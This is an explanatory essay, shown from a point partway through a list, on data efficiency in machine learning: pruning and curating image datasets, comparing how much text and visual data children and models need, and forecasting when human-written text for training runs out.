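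2. Compute each example's margin, *m* = *y*(*w*·*x*), where *x* is the input, *w* the trial student's weights and *y* the correct answer, +1 or −1. An example with a large margin is easy, because it lies far on the correct side of the boundary between yes and no.
3. Keep the fraction *f* of examples with the smallest margins.
4. Train a new student on those alone.

When training examples are chosen at random, the student's error falls in proportion to 1/*n*, so halving it takes twice as many examples. If a perfect ranking is used to choose them, the error can fall exponentially or faster, and a fixed number of extra examples is enough to halve it each time. This is because the student already answers most random examples correctly, while examples near the decision boundary keep giving it new information.

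The error keeps falling exponentially only if *f*, the fraction of examples kept, shrinks as the pool grows. For any fixed *f*, the error soon goes back to falling as 1/*n*. The exponential law therefore relates error to the number of examples left after pruning, and the pool they are drawn from has to keep growing. When the pool is small, keeping the easy examples works better, because the student needs to learn roughly where the boundary is before finer detail helps.

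The ranking also has to be almost perfect. If the trial student's boundary is 10 degrees off the teacher's, keeping less than 24% of a very large pool brings no further gain. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. A perfect ranking requires measuring margins from the teacher's boundary, which is what the student is supposed to learn.

### Pruning photographs

Sorscher and colleagues then pruned real datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, they scored each picture by the average error of several briefly trained networks on it. As the theory predicted, keeping the hard pictures worked better when the starting dataset was large, and keeping the easy ones worked better when it was small. The error fell faster than a power law on CIFAR-10, on pictures of house numbers and on ImageNet.

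ImageNet could be pruned much less than the theory might suggest. Only a few of eight published scoring methods could match the full dataset's performance with noticeably fewer images, and they still needed about 80% of them. The group's own method did as well without labels. It sorts the images into clusters of similar pictures and treats those far from the centre of their cluster as hard. Among the pictures of black swans, the easiest were nearly alike and the hardest were unusual. All the methods made rare categories even rarer, so the group had to rebalance the categories after pruning.

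Dropping a fifth of ImageNet is a small reduction. Even removing a fifth at random would raise an error rate of 25% only to about 27%, given the exponent of 0.309 that Hestness and colleagues measured for ImageNet. Sorscher and colleagues suggest that ImageNet is hard to prune because people had already removed its uninformative pictures. They expect that pruning could remove more from larger raw collections.

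Fine-tuning data were easier to prune. A vision transformer pretrained on the 14-million-image version of ImageNet did at least as well after fine-tuning on a chosen tenth of CIFAR-10 as it did after fine-tuning on the full dataset.

### When hard examples mislead

Many pruning methods do worse than random selection when they keep 30% of the data or less. Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, explain why this happens to methods that score every example and keep those on one side of a cut-off. When there is plenty of data, such a method removes whole regions of it, so the network trains on examples that no longer resemble the ones it will be used on. Random selection avoids this because it keeps a smaller sample from the same distribution.

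Ayed and Hayou illustrate this with a yes-or-no task whose labels are noisy, so an input far on the "yes" side is occasionally labelled "no". A score that favours surprising labels picks some useful examples near the boundary and some of these rare exceptions. When they kept only 20% of the data, every example left on the "yes" side was labelled "no" and every example left on the "no" side was labelled "yes", so a network trained on them would learn the rule backwards.

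They prove that for yes-or-no tasks, if the network is large enough, any scoring method that uses the labels will do worse than random selection once the fraction of images kept is low enough, even with more data. The theorem does not cover scores that ignore the labels, such as Sorscher and colleagues' cluster-based scores, but these still leave the network without information about the deleted regions. The 30% figure comes from experiments, because the theorems do not give the fraction. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three scoring methods consistently did worse than random selection below about that level.

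Their remedy is to include some random examples in the selection. Suppose 200 examples are to be kept from a pool of 1,000. The method selects 180 by score and draws the other 20 at random from the remaining 820. Each of those 20 counts as 41 examples in training, so together they represent all 820. In the yes-or-no task, with less severe pruning, this method needed two to three times fewer examples than random selection to reach the same error. When only 10% of the data was kept, random selection was still better. On photographs, the method could beat random selection, but not always by a significant margin, and the right share of random examples was hard to find in advance.

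The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Sorscher and colleagues' theory assumes a simple boundary between classes and correct labels. Ayed and Hayou also saw pruning beat the power law on artificial data of that kind. It did badly on data with a complicated boundary or noisy labels when they kept only a small share of the examples. Photographs with web labels are more like the second case. Ayed and Hayou leave open whether any scoring method combined with their remedy can beat the power law.

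### From a web crawl to a training set

Raw web collections contain so many duplicates, product shots and pictures of text that a selection from them can be far stricter. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, describe how Meta reduced 1.2 billion web images to 142 million for the network of that name, which learns without labels:

1. They picked trusted datasets, including ImageNet, a collection of landmarks and several sets of finely distinguished categories.
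2. They gathered pictures from web pages, filtered out unsafe ones and blurred faces, which left 1.2 billion.
3. They removed near-duplicates, along with anything that nearly matched a test image.
4. A network pretrained on the 14 million images of the full ImageNet turned each picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures had similar lists.
5. For each picture in a large trusted dataset, they took its four or so nearest neighbours from the web pool. For small datasets, they grouped the pool into clusters and sampled from the cluster that each trusted picture belonged to.

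Selecting the images took less than two days on 160 processors. To test the selection, Oquab and colleagues trained the same network for the same number of steps on the chosen images and on 142 million random ones from the same source. A simple classifier on top of the network identified plant and animal species in the iNaturalist 2021 test with 86.4% accuracy when the network had been trained on the chosen images, and 76.4% when it had been trained on the random ones. On ImageNet the scores were 85.8% and 83.3%.

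Training on ImageNet's own 14 million images also gave better results on most tests than training on ten times as many random web images, and it scored 85.6% on iNaturalist. It did worse at labelling every pixel in a scene and slightly worse at recognising places.

Siméoni and colleagues chose DINOv3's images from its pool of 17 billion. They used DINOv2 to describe each image, then grouped the images into 200 million small clusters, those into 8 million larger ones, and so on through three more levels to 25,000. Sampling evenly across this hierarchy produced the 1,689 million images and kept common kinds of picture from crowding out rare ones. They added pictures that resembled trusted datasets, as in DINOv2, and some public datasets unchanged. One training step in ten used only ImageNet.

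To see what each part contributed, they trained networks for a fifth of the usual number of steps:

| Training images | ImageNet | iNaturalist 2021 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 84.8% | 70.1% | 70.3% |
| Balanced clusters | 85.4% | 81.3% | 72.3% |
| Similar to trusted datasets | 86.7% | 86.0% | 70.7% |
| Full mixture | 87.2% | 87.0% | 72.8% |

Selection cut the error on species from 29.9% to 13.0%, but it cut the error on ImageNet by only about a sixth, partly because the mixture included ImageNet. Training did not exhaust the raw pool, since at the usual batch size each network trained on about 820 million samples, less than 5% of the pool.

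The ObjectNet column is relevant to unusual poses because the test uses pictures of household objects at odd angles and in odd places. Choosing pictures that resemble trusted ones gained almost nothing on this test, while choosing for variety gained two points. Trusted datasets mostly show things the usual way up, so a search for similar pictures would tend to leave out a picture of a sideways bus.

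*In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025) criticises both DINO datasets for selecting images based on the tests. It warns that a network trained this way may be fragile on data unlike the tests, and notes that some benchmark images appeared up to 100 times as often as others. Its own training set contains 2 billion web images with much lighter filtering, including a step that adjusts how often an image appears according to how badly an earlier network reconstructed it. Some of the gains in the table probably come from selecting images based on the tests, though Oquab and colleagues also saw a large improvement on iNaturalist, which they had not used to choose their images.

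### A set ten times smaller

LingBot-Vision, released in July 2026, tests whether a much smaller selection of images can compete with DINOv3's. Fu and colleagues followed the DINOv2 recipe, keeping about 143 million of 2 billion web images and adding about 17 million from public datasets. For most of the tests below, they left the network unchanged and trained only a simple layer on top.

| | LingBot-Vision | DINOv3 | DINOv2 |
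|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 161 million | About 1.7 billion | 142 million |
| Parameters | 1.1 billion | 6.7 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Estimating depth indoors (error, lower is better) | 0.296 | 0.309 | 0.372 |
| Estimating depth on roads (error, lower is better) | 2.552 | 2.346 | 2.624 |
| Labelling pixels, ADE20K | 53.5 | 55.9 | 49.5 |
| Labelling pixels, Cityscapes | 79.6 | 81.1 | 75.6 |
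| Labelling pixels, Pascal VOC | 87.5 | 86.6 | 83.1 |
| Following objects in video, DAVIS | 70.0 | 71.1 | 63.9 |
| Classifying ImageNet | 86.3% | 87.9% | 87.0% |

LingBot-Vision had a tenth of DINOv3's images and a sixth of its parameters, but beat it on two tests and came close on the others. DINOv2 had about as many images as LingBot-Vision and the same number of parameters, yet did clearly worse on most tests of spatial detail, so the choice of images cannot be the main reason for LingBot-Vision's results.

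Fu and colleagues credit the training task. Methods of this type hide random patches of an image and train the network to fill them in. LingBot-Vision also hides the patches that contain object edges and trains the network to predict where the edges run. In a trial on ImageNet alone, this raised the share of accurate depth estimates from 81.4% to 84.7% without adding images.

On ImageNet, LingBot-Vision fell behind even DINOv2. It may have been trained on too few ImageNet pictures, since the standard subset made up less than 1% of its training samples, compared with at least 10% of DINOv3's. Fu and colleagues think their method favours local detail over recognising the whole image. LingBot-Vision and DINOv3 differ in task, network and dataset, so comparing them doesn't show how much LingBot-Vision would gain from ten times as many images.

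### A contest with a fixed pool

Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, set up a contest that removes most of these complications. Every entrant gets the same pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from the web and chooses which to keep. The organisers' code then trains a CLIP model of a fixed design on 12.8 billion samples, repeating the pairs as often as necessary, and tests it on 38 tasks. The contest also has three smaller divisions. These are the organisers' own results with the full pool:

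| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet accuracy | Average over 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 62.1% |
| The rule LAION used | 1.3 billion | 75.5% | 63.6% |
| Best 30% by match between image and caption | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 65.0% |
| The same, and similar to ImageNet pictures | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 66.3% |

The last filter discarded 89% of the pool and raised ImageNet accuracy by 6.9 points. The average across all the tests rose by only 4.2 points, so part of the ImageNet gain came from choosing pictures like those in ImageNet. A larger model trained on LAION's 2.3 billion English pairs scored 78.5% on ImageNet with nine times as much compute. Random subsets of the pool never beat the whole pool, and small ones were much worse, so the benefit came from which pairs the filter kept.

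The best fraction of the data to keep also shrank as the pool grew, much as Sorscher and colleagues' theory predicts. In the smallest division, with 12.8 million pairs, the strictest filter reached 3.9% accuracy on ImageNet, below the 5.1% reached by the plain 30% rule. With 1.28 billion pairs, the strictest filter did better, reaching 63.1% compared with 57.8% for the 30% rule.

In all these cases the share kept is about a tenth, far below the level at which Ayed and Hayou saw pruning fail. Pruning probably works here because most images in a raw web pool are of little use, whereas CIFAR-10 contains few useless images. Satellite images seem to be an even more extreme case. *Less Is More* (2026) found that pretraining on 1% of one satellite archive, chosen for variety both between and within images, gave better results than pretraining on all of it. On a second archive, the same method only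 matched the full set.

### More from the same images

A better training recipe can also replace extra images. Vision transformers trained on ImageNet alone had been less accurate than convolutional networks. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, trained an 86-million-parameter vision transformer designed by Dosovitskiy and colleagues on ImageNet alone. The network, DeiT, reached 83.1% accuracy after about three days on one machine. Its training relied on heavy augmentation, with several altered copies of the same picture in each batch.

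DeiT also used distillation, in which one network learns from another's answers. Half of its loss came from the true label and half from the label that a trained convolutional network gave to the same altered picture. This helps when augmentation makes the true label wrong. If a photograph labelled "cat" is mostly landscape, a crop may contain no cat, and the convolutional network's label will usually reflect that.

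Distillation raised the best score to 85.2%, against 84.15% for the same design pretrained on JFT-300M, so better training made up for using a dataset more than 200 times smaller. The much larger ViT-H/14, also pretrained on JFT-300M, still scored higher. ImageNet's test images also come from the same source as its training images, which favours a network trained only on ImageNet.

The choice of teacher also mattered. Touvron and colleagues found that a transformer teacher that scored 81.8% produced students that scored 81.9%, while a convolutional teacher that scored 81.7% produced students that scored 82.7%. They think the convolutional network passed on some of its built-in assumptions about images to its students. DeiT's teacher had trained only on ImageNet, so in this case the result did not depend on a larger dataset.

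### The images behind the selection

The curated datasets do have larger ones behind them:

| Training set | Images kept | Pool | Network that helped to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 142 million | 1.2 billion | One pretrained on ImageNet's 14 million images |
| DINOv3 | 1,689 million | About 17 billion | DINOv2 |
| LingBot-Vision | 161 million | 2 billion | DINOv2 |
| DataComp's best | 1.4 billion | 12.8 billion | OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million pairs |

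The dependence goes back several steps. Fu and colleagues relied on DINOv2, which was developed using ImageNet and its human-checked pictures. DataComp's pool contains the pictures that remained after Gadre and colleagues tried to download about 40 billion.

Curation still saves a great deal of computing, because the choosing network processes each picture only once, while training may show it many times. Sorscher and colleagues add that one well-chosen set could be used to train many later models, so the selection would not have to be repeated for each one. A group that reuses the 1.4 billion pairs needs neither the pool nor CLIP. But LingBot-Vision does not show that 161 million images are enough to learn what it learned, because the choice of those images carries information about which of the other 1.8 billion were not worth keeping. DataComp's smaller divisions do not show how small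 the pool could be, because they shrink the pool and the amount of training together.

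## How much data do people need by comparison?

A person hears and reads something like 200 million words by adulthood, and the leading language models train on roughly 50,000 to 500,000 times as much text. The gap for images is smaller and harder to measure, because children spend all their waking hours looking at things, though mostly at the same things. Making language models larger would close only a small part of the gap in text, if the fitted scaling laws hold for much larger models.

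### Words heard and read

The figure of 200 million comes from *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. At that rate, 18 years with 16 waking hours a day come to about 210 million words. He puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is about 50,000 times the person's total and 100 trillion is about 500,000 times, so the "close to a million fold" difference he mentions is the top of his range.

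Patel's rate of 2,000 words per waking hour is probably too high. It implies nearly 12 million words a year, while *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, cites an estimate that children under four hear a few million adult words a year. The abstract of *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that a child can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words. Even a deliberately absurd calculation in *AI Learning Efficiency*, which assumes 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day, reaches only 105 million words by the age of four.

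The person's total could therefore be several times smaller than Patel's estimate, but this matters little when the gap is so large. The LessWrong essay lists the training sets of four open models, which range from 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3 to 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, or 74,000 to 200,000 times Patel's estimate.

However, people and language models do not learn the same things. A leading model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about tax law and organic chemistry, and nobody learns all of that from 200 million words. Developers also use more text than they need, because extra text costs them almost nothing. A fairer test is to train a network on as many words as a child encounters and see what it learns.

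### Language models on a child's ration

The BabyLM Challenge has run that test every year since 2023. Entrants may train on up to 100 million words in the main track and up to 10 million in the small track (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). The rules also limit them to about ten passes through the text. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) explains that children do not hear the same thing dozens or hundreds of times.

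Networks learn a good deal of grammar from this much text. The standard test, BLiMP, gives a model two sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table", and checks whether it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. Guessing scores 50%. By May 2026 the best English entry in the main track had reached 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). In 2025 Charpentier and colleagues found that some entries were comparable on this test to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

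Knowledge of the world is much weaker. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, compare ten of the best entries in the small track as of 8 September 2026:

| Test | Range of scores | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 67.1 to 73.1 | 50 |
| Where an object is after several moves | 16.6 to 29.4 | About 20, with five possible answers |
| Everyday physical actions | 36.1 to 40.7 | 37.5 |

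The score expected from guessing on the moved-objects test assumes that the 2026 version still offers five answers, as the 2025 version did. Models trained on the full 100 million words scored below both people and the Llama model on a set of language-understanding tasks in 2025. Another study found that they were also much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks an ordinary rule of conversation, such as the rule to be relevant.

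The contest is slightly unfair to the networks because children learn some things, such as what happens to a dropped cup, from experience rather than from sentences. It still shows that the standard methods learn less from 100 million words than a child does.

Progress on the problem has been slow. In 2025, the best entry in the main track averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, below the 63.0 scored by the previous year's winning method. Changes to the network or the training task helped most. The most popular idea, putting easy text before hard text, helped less. The leading entry in September 2026 came from an AI system that planned and ran the research itself, and its second model raised the overall score from 42.02 to 42.25.

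### What a child sees

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. People move their eyes about three times a second, so the child has taken roughly 170 million looks at the world. By 18, the total is about 1.1 billion, or two thirds of the number of images in DINOv3's training set. If looks and images were equivalent, people and vision networks would learn from similar amounts of data.

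A child's visual experience is not equivalent to a web dataset. The child sees the same kitchen thousands of times, while the dataset contains few pictures of any one kitchen. But the child also sees the kitchen's chairs from every side, and web photographs rarely show the same chair that way.

*Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) tested what this kind of experience can teach by training networks on raw, unlabelled video from cameras that individual young children wore on their heads. A simple classifier added to the trained networks could tell apart many of the things in the child's surroundings, and could recognise new examples of a category after a handful of labelled ones.

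*Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (Orhan and Lake, 2023) trained standard networks on 200 hours of video that one child's camera had recorded over two years. The networks had no labels and no special assumptions about objects. On average, the best ones reached about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet. The video covers only about 2% of the time a child is awake in two years, so the result is more impressive than the score suggests.

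In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network to match video frames with what people were saying at the time, using 61 hours of recordings of a child between 6 and 25 months old. The network then picked which of four pictures matched a word such as "ball". It was right 61.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing and 66.7% for CLIP, which had learned from 400 million image-text pairs. The test pictures came from the same child's recordings, which gave the network an advantage over CLIP.

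These studies show that networks can learn a lot from a small fraction of a child's experience, but not how much more they would need to match a person. Orhan tried to estimate this in *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need in order to achieve human-level object recognition?* (2021) by training networks on increasing amounts of video and extrapolating to human accuracy on ImageNet. His estimates ranged from a million to a billion years of visual experience.

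Two years later, in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity with human-like visual experience* (2023), he enlarged the networks and the images along with the data. He now estimated that a network of 2.5 billion parameters would need 20,000 hours of video to reach human-level object recognition, an amount of visual experience a child would accumulate by about the age of five.

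Both numbers are extrapolations. The later study went no further than 5,000 hours and 633 million parameters, and when a curve rises slowly, a small change in its fit can greatly change the amount of data it predicts for a distant target. But the direction of the change is consistent with Zhai and colleagues' finding that their tiny network gained nothing from 100 times as many images. An estimate that holds the network's size fixed can greatly overstate how much data is needed.

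In one comparison, the animal and the network had nearly the same experience. Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, raised newborn chicks in chambers where they saw a single object, and trained vision transformers on simulated views from inside such a chamber. Both learned to recognise the object from new angles. The writer Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, cites this study and the one by Vong and colleagues as evidence that networks are about as data-efficient as brains in narrow, like-for-like tests. Because the chamber held only one object, the chick experiment could not test whether the chicks or the transformers transferred what they had learned to a second object.

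### Did evolution do the pretraining?

Many people object that a newborn is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, whereas a network starts from random numbers. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a pretrained brain. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1% to 2% codes for proteins, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. The genome is smaller than he says. It has about 3 billion letters, and each is one of four, which takes two bits to store, so the whole genome fits into about 750 megabytes.

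This rules out the idea that people inherit finished knowledge the way a fine-tuned model inherits its parameters. It does not limit how much data evolution saved, because even a short inherited rule can save a great deal. The rule that rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged takes one line to write down, and networks with such geometry built in reached data exponents more than twice as high as that of a network without it. A genome has plenty of room for a wiring plan, a learning rule and a few drives such as curiosity.

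Patel accepts something close to this, comparing evolution's role to the search for good training settings and loss functions. In that form, the objection explains why people learn from less data but doesn't make the gap any smaller. The computer scientist Albert Gu writes in *More learning, less data* that human learning shows some more sample-efficient combination of algorithm, objective and architecture must exist.

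What people learn earlier in life gives them a separate head start, which distorts many popular comparisons. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), who changed the graphics of a simple video game so that players could no longer recognize ladders, enemies and platforms. Without the main visual clues, people took over 20 minutes to finish the game instead of under two. A learning program that had never relied on those clues was hardly affected.

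Driving is the best-known example. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, but after 16 years of watching things move. Patel counts those years and still finds that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. The ratio depends on what one counts. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. At 30 miles an hour, the 10 billion miles that Tesla's customers have driven with its software would take about 3,600 times as long, but the 200 million miles that Waymo's cars have driven themselves would take only about 70 times as long. Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. According to the LessWrong essay, a car's computer can hold only a small network, which needs more data to make up for its size.

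### The senses left out of the count

Patel's figure of 200 million words excludes everything a person sees, hears and touches. LeCun calculated that a child's optic nerves carry about 1.15 million gigabytes by the age of four, many times more than the text used to train a language model. He assumed 2 million nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second for 16,000 hours.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* corrects this with a lower rate of about 10 bits a second per fibre, taken from measurements of guinea pig eyes, and allows for the overlap between the two eyes. The total is then about 300,000 gigabytes by the age of 12. By this measure, the child has still received about 15 times the information in a corpus of 40 trillion tokens.

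Gwern considers the raw rate meaningless because most of what the eye receives is predictable from what it received a moment earlier. Someone who stares at a computer screen for an hour receives gigabytes but learns little. Gwern argues that an image can be reduced to a few hundred or a thousand tokens. A person who took in 250 tokens of new visual information every waking second until the age of 18 would receive about 95 billion tokens. Patel's estimate is similar, at tens to hundreds of billions. Including sensory data counted this way reduces the gap from around 100,000-fold to between 100-fold and a few thousand-fold.

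Patel does not think sensory input closes even that much of the gap, because blind and deaf people lack most of this input and are just as intelligent. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes makes the same point in a reply to the LessWrong essay. He roughly estimates that over 99% of sensory data is visual, yet says that people blind from birth, and deafblind people, are about as competent as anyone else except where the missing sense matters directly.

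This is a strong argument against explaining general intelligence by the quantity of visual data. Blind children still hear, touch and move about, and handling a chair may teach them the same facts about chairs as looking at it, with far fewer bits. Patel also claims that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. That is doubtful for those who grow up among signers, because they see language all day.

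The argument also has little bearing on image recognition. People blind from birth provide no evidence of how many images it takes to learn to see, so the relevant figure is the child's 170 million looks.

### Would a bigger network need less data?

The human brain has on the order of 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Patel estimates that a leading model has roughly 5 trillion parameters, so if one synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is about 20 times as large. Larger models need less data to reach a given loss, so perhaps people learn from little text because their brains are so large.

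The two-term scaling law can be used to calculate how much data a larger model could save. It gives the loss as *E* plus a size term *A*/*N*^α and a data term *B*/*D*^β. Suppose a model is compute-optimal, meaning that its developers divided their computing budget between size and data in the way that minimizes the loss.

1. Compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so 1% more parameters costs the same as 1% more data. At the best division, both must lower the loss equally, which requires α*A*/*N*^α = β*B*/*D*^β.
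2. The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two together are (1 + β/α) times the data term.
3. With unlimited parameters the size term disappears. The loss stays the same if the data term grows by the factor 1 + β/α to fill its place.
4. The data term shrinks as *D*^(−β), so the model can reach the same loss with (1 + β/α)^(1/β) times less data.

*A* and *B* cancel out, leaving only the exponents. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* gives α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, from its fit to the Chinchilla experiments. Then 1 + β/α is 1.82, and 1.82^(1/0.28) is about 8.5, so a network of unlimited size would need about 8.5 times less text. Patel rounds this to 10. He considers people thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than the models, so he concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

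The result holds under the known corrections to the exponents. With Besiroglu and colleagues' estimates, 0.348 and 0.366, the saving falls to a factor of 7.1. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) remeasured the points in one of the original graphs and found that the uncertainty in β/(α + β) was more than 40 times what the first team had reported. But varying that ratio across the new range, with β held at 0.366, still gives savings between about 6 and 7.5. Two equal exponents would both have to be about 0.064 to explain a 50,000-fold gap.

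The weaker point is that the law has to be extrapolated far beyond the original runs, which used 5 billion to 500 billion tokens and models of up to 16 billion parameters. A person's 200 million words are 1/25 of the smallest amount of text, and the brain has about 6,000 times as many synapses as the largest model had parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the law did badly on the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, and left them out of their main fit. Some of those models had losses up to 70% higher than models with similar compute, so very large networks trained on very little text may do worse than the law predicts, at least with ordinary training.

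Videau and colleagues added an exponent *k* to the law. This does not change the formula for the saving, because both sides of the comparison are raised to the same power, but it does change the fitted exponents. Extra text helped larger models more, so *k* is below 1, and the exponents inside the brackets must be larger to produce the same fall in loss. Larger exponents mean a smaller saving; doubling both Chinchilla exponents, for instance, would cut it from 8.5 to 2.9. The correction therefore probably strengthens Patel's conclusion.

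Better training could save more data than size alone, since the law describes models that see each text only once. Using 200 million tokens, Kim and colleagues estimated that unlimited compute and a training recipe designed for scarce data had the same effect as five times as much text. The LessWrong essay reports that showing a model the same text up to four times works almost as well as showing it an equal amount of new text. If that fourfold saving multiplied fully with the 8.5-fold saving, the total would be 34-fold, and a gap of more than 1,000-fold would remain.

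Two other objections to the calculation are more serious. First, it estimates how much text a larger network would need to predict words as well as a leading model does, which people cannot do. According to the LessWrong essay, language models were already better than people at predicting the next word by 2022. The law does not give the amount of text needed to match a person's abilities, however people acquire them. Second, the exponents come from text. In Orhan's estimates for vision, enlarging the network and its images along with the data cut the experience required from at least a million years to about two years. Both figures are extrapolations, but the reduction is far more than 8.5-fold.

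### Learning within a prompt

An adult learning a new skill has decades of experience, so the fairest comparison may be with a trained model that learns from its prompt. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that a leading model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once. Compared this way, much of the difference in data efficiency disappears.

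Models need a great deal of text to develop this ability. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to use prompts to test the BabyLM entries but gave up, because models trained on so few words could not reliably learn from prompts. They cite earlier work that found the internal circuits for this kind of learning form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is 12 to 25 times what the person in Patel's comparison has heard and read by 18. Children can learn a new word from one example after far less language than that.

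Patel argues that even finished models need huge amounts of data to learn each additional lasting skill. Companies hire hundreds of specialists to produce examples for a single kind of office work, he writes, and a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at an exercise that a student would do once or twice. "You don't need 100 different professors to learn a new programming language", he notes. Some of this spending may be a choice, because a company that sells one model to millions of customers can afford to overtrain it.

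Some programs learn new tasks from as little practice as people get, by using more computation on each experience. EfficientZero V2 builds its own model of a video game, which it uses to plan its moves and learn more from past ones. After about two hours of play per game, it beat the human benchmark on 15 of 26 Atari games. On nine of the others, people did better than every deep learning method in the comparison. Most of those nine games require long exploration before the player scores any points.

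## Will data efficiency limit further progress in AI?

Poor data efficiency has not stopped AI from improving, because developers have generated or bought the data they need. It holds AI back most where data are hard to generate, or where too few people need a skill to justify the cost of teaching it to a model. Robots that must work in unfamiliar rooms are the clearest example. Whether the problem remains limited to such areas depends on how well models can apply what they have learned to new situations, and on whether AI systems can find better learning methods themselves.

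### How much text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the research group Epoch AI, estimated the world's stock of public, human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes text too poor to train on and allows for training a model on the same text several times. The paper gave an 80% chance that developers would be using the whole stock at some point between 2026 and 2032.

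In 2022, the same project forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. The forecast was wrong mainly because it put the stock at only about 10 trillion tokens. Later experiments found that carefully filtered web text can train a model better than books and scientific papers, which raised the estimated stock about fivefold. Others found that a model can train on the same text several times without much harm, which added a further factor of 2 to 5. Together, these corrections raise the original figure to between 100 and 250 trillion tokens, close to the new estimate.

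The date when the text runs out also depends on how developers use it. For a fixed amount of training compute, a model performs best with roughly 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters, and Villalobos and colleagues expected a training run of about that scale in 2028. But many developers train a smaller model on more text because it costs less to run. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 10 times as much text as this ratio recommends. If all developers used five times the recommended amount, the text would run out by 2027, and if they used 100 times as much, it would run out by 2025.

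It is too early to tell whether the 2024 forecast was right, because the period it covers has only just begun. Patel estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. That range overlaps with the estimated stock, so the largest training sets may already be about that large. Companies don't publish the sizes of their training sets, and other models probably generated some of the tokens.

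Running out of text would not stop progress suddenly. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that developers could keep enlarging models trained on a fixed amount of text and, before improvement levelled off, gain about as much as a 100-fold increase in compute would normally bring. They thought progress beyond 2030 would need generated data, data other than text, or better data efficiency. They expected these efforts to succeed because companies would invest much more in them as text became scarce.

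News reports made the forecast sound more abrupt. Quach (2024), in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, reported on a Stanford publication that used Epoch's projections to warn that the largest models could run out of new text by the end of that year. The study's leader told her that companies would not feel the shortage much until at least the end of the decade. In PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out of human-written* (2024), Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu was more pessimistic, saying that AI might struggle to keep up its pace once it had used up the available human-written text.

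These estimates are for text. Villalobos and colleagues expected text to run short before images and video, which are easier to generate. They counted an image as about 30 tokens, so even the 100 billion pictures of WebLI-100B come to only 3 trillion tokens. Image datasets also show little sign of a shortage, since Meta discarded about nine tenths of its pool when it chose the training images for DINOv3. Pictures of rare things and unusual poses are scarce, however, and the total number of photographs in the world is almost no guide to how many of those exist.

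### "We have but one internet"

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, made the best-known statement that pretraining is running out of data. Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* reports that Sutskever told the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that pretraining "will unquestionably end", because computing power keeps growing while "we have but one internet". He compared the data to fossil fuel, which people can burn only once.

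In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and that this was a more basic problem than the supply of data. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, with even more practice. He thinks this helps explain why a model can score highly on hard programming tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and then bring back the first. Developers may add to the problem by designing training exercises that look like the tests.

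Sutskever also answers the objection that evolution pretrained people. He accepts it for sight and movement, which our ancestors depended on for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and those are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He concludes that people may have a better way of learning. The inference is a little hasty, since mathematics may depend on older abilities such as language and a sense of space. Still, it is a better argument than the one about how much a genome can store, because it relies on what people can learn.

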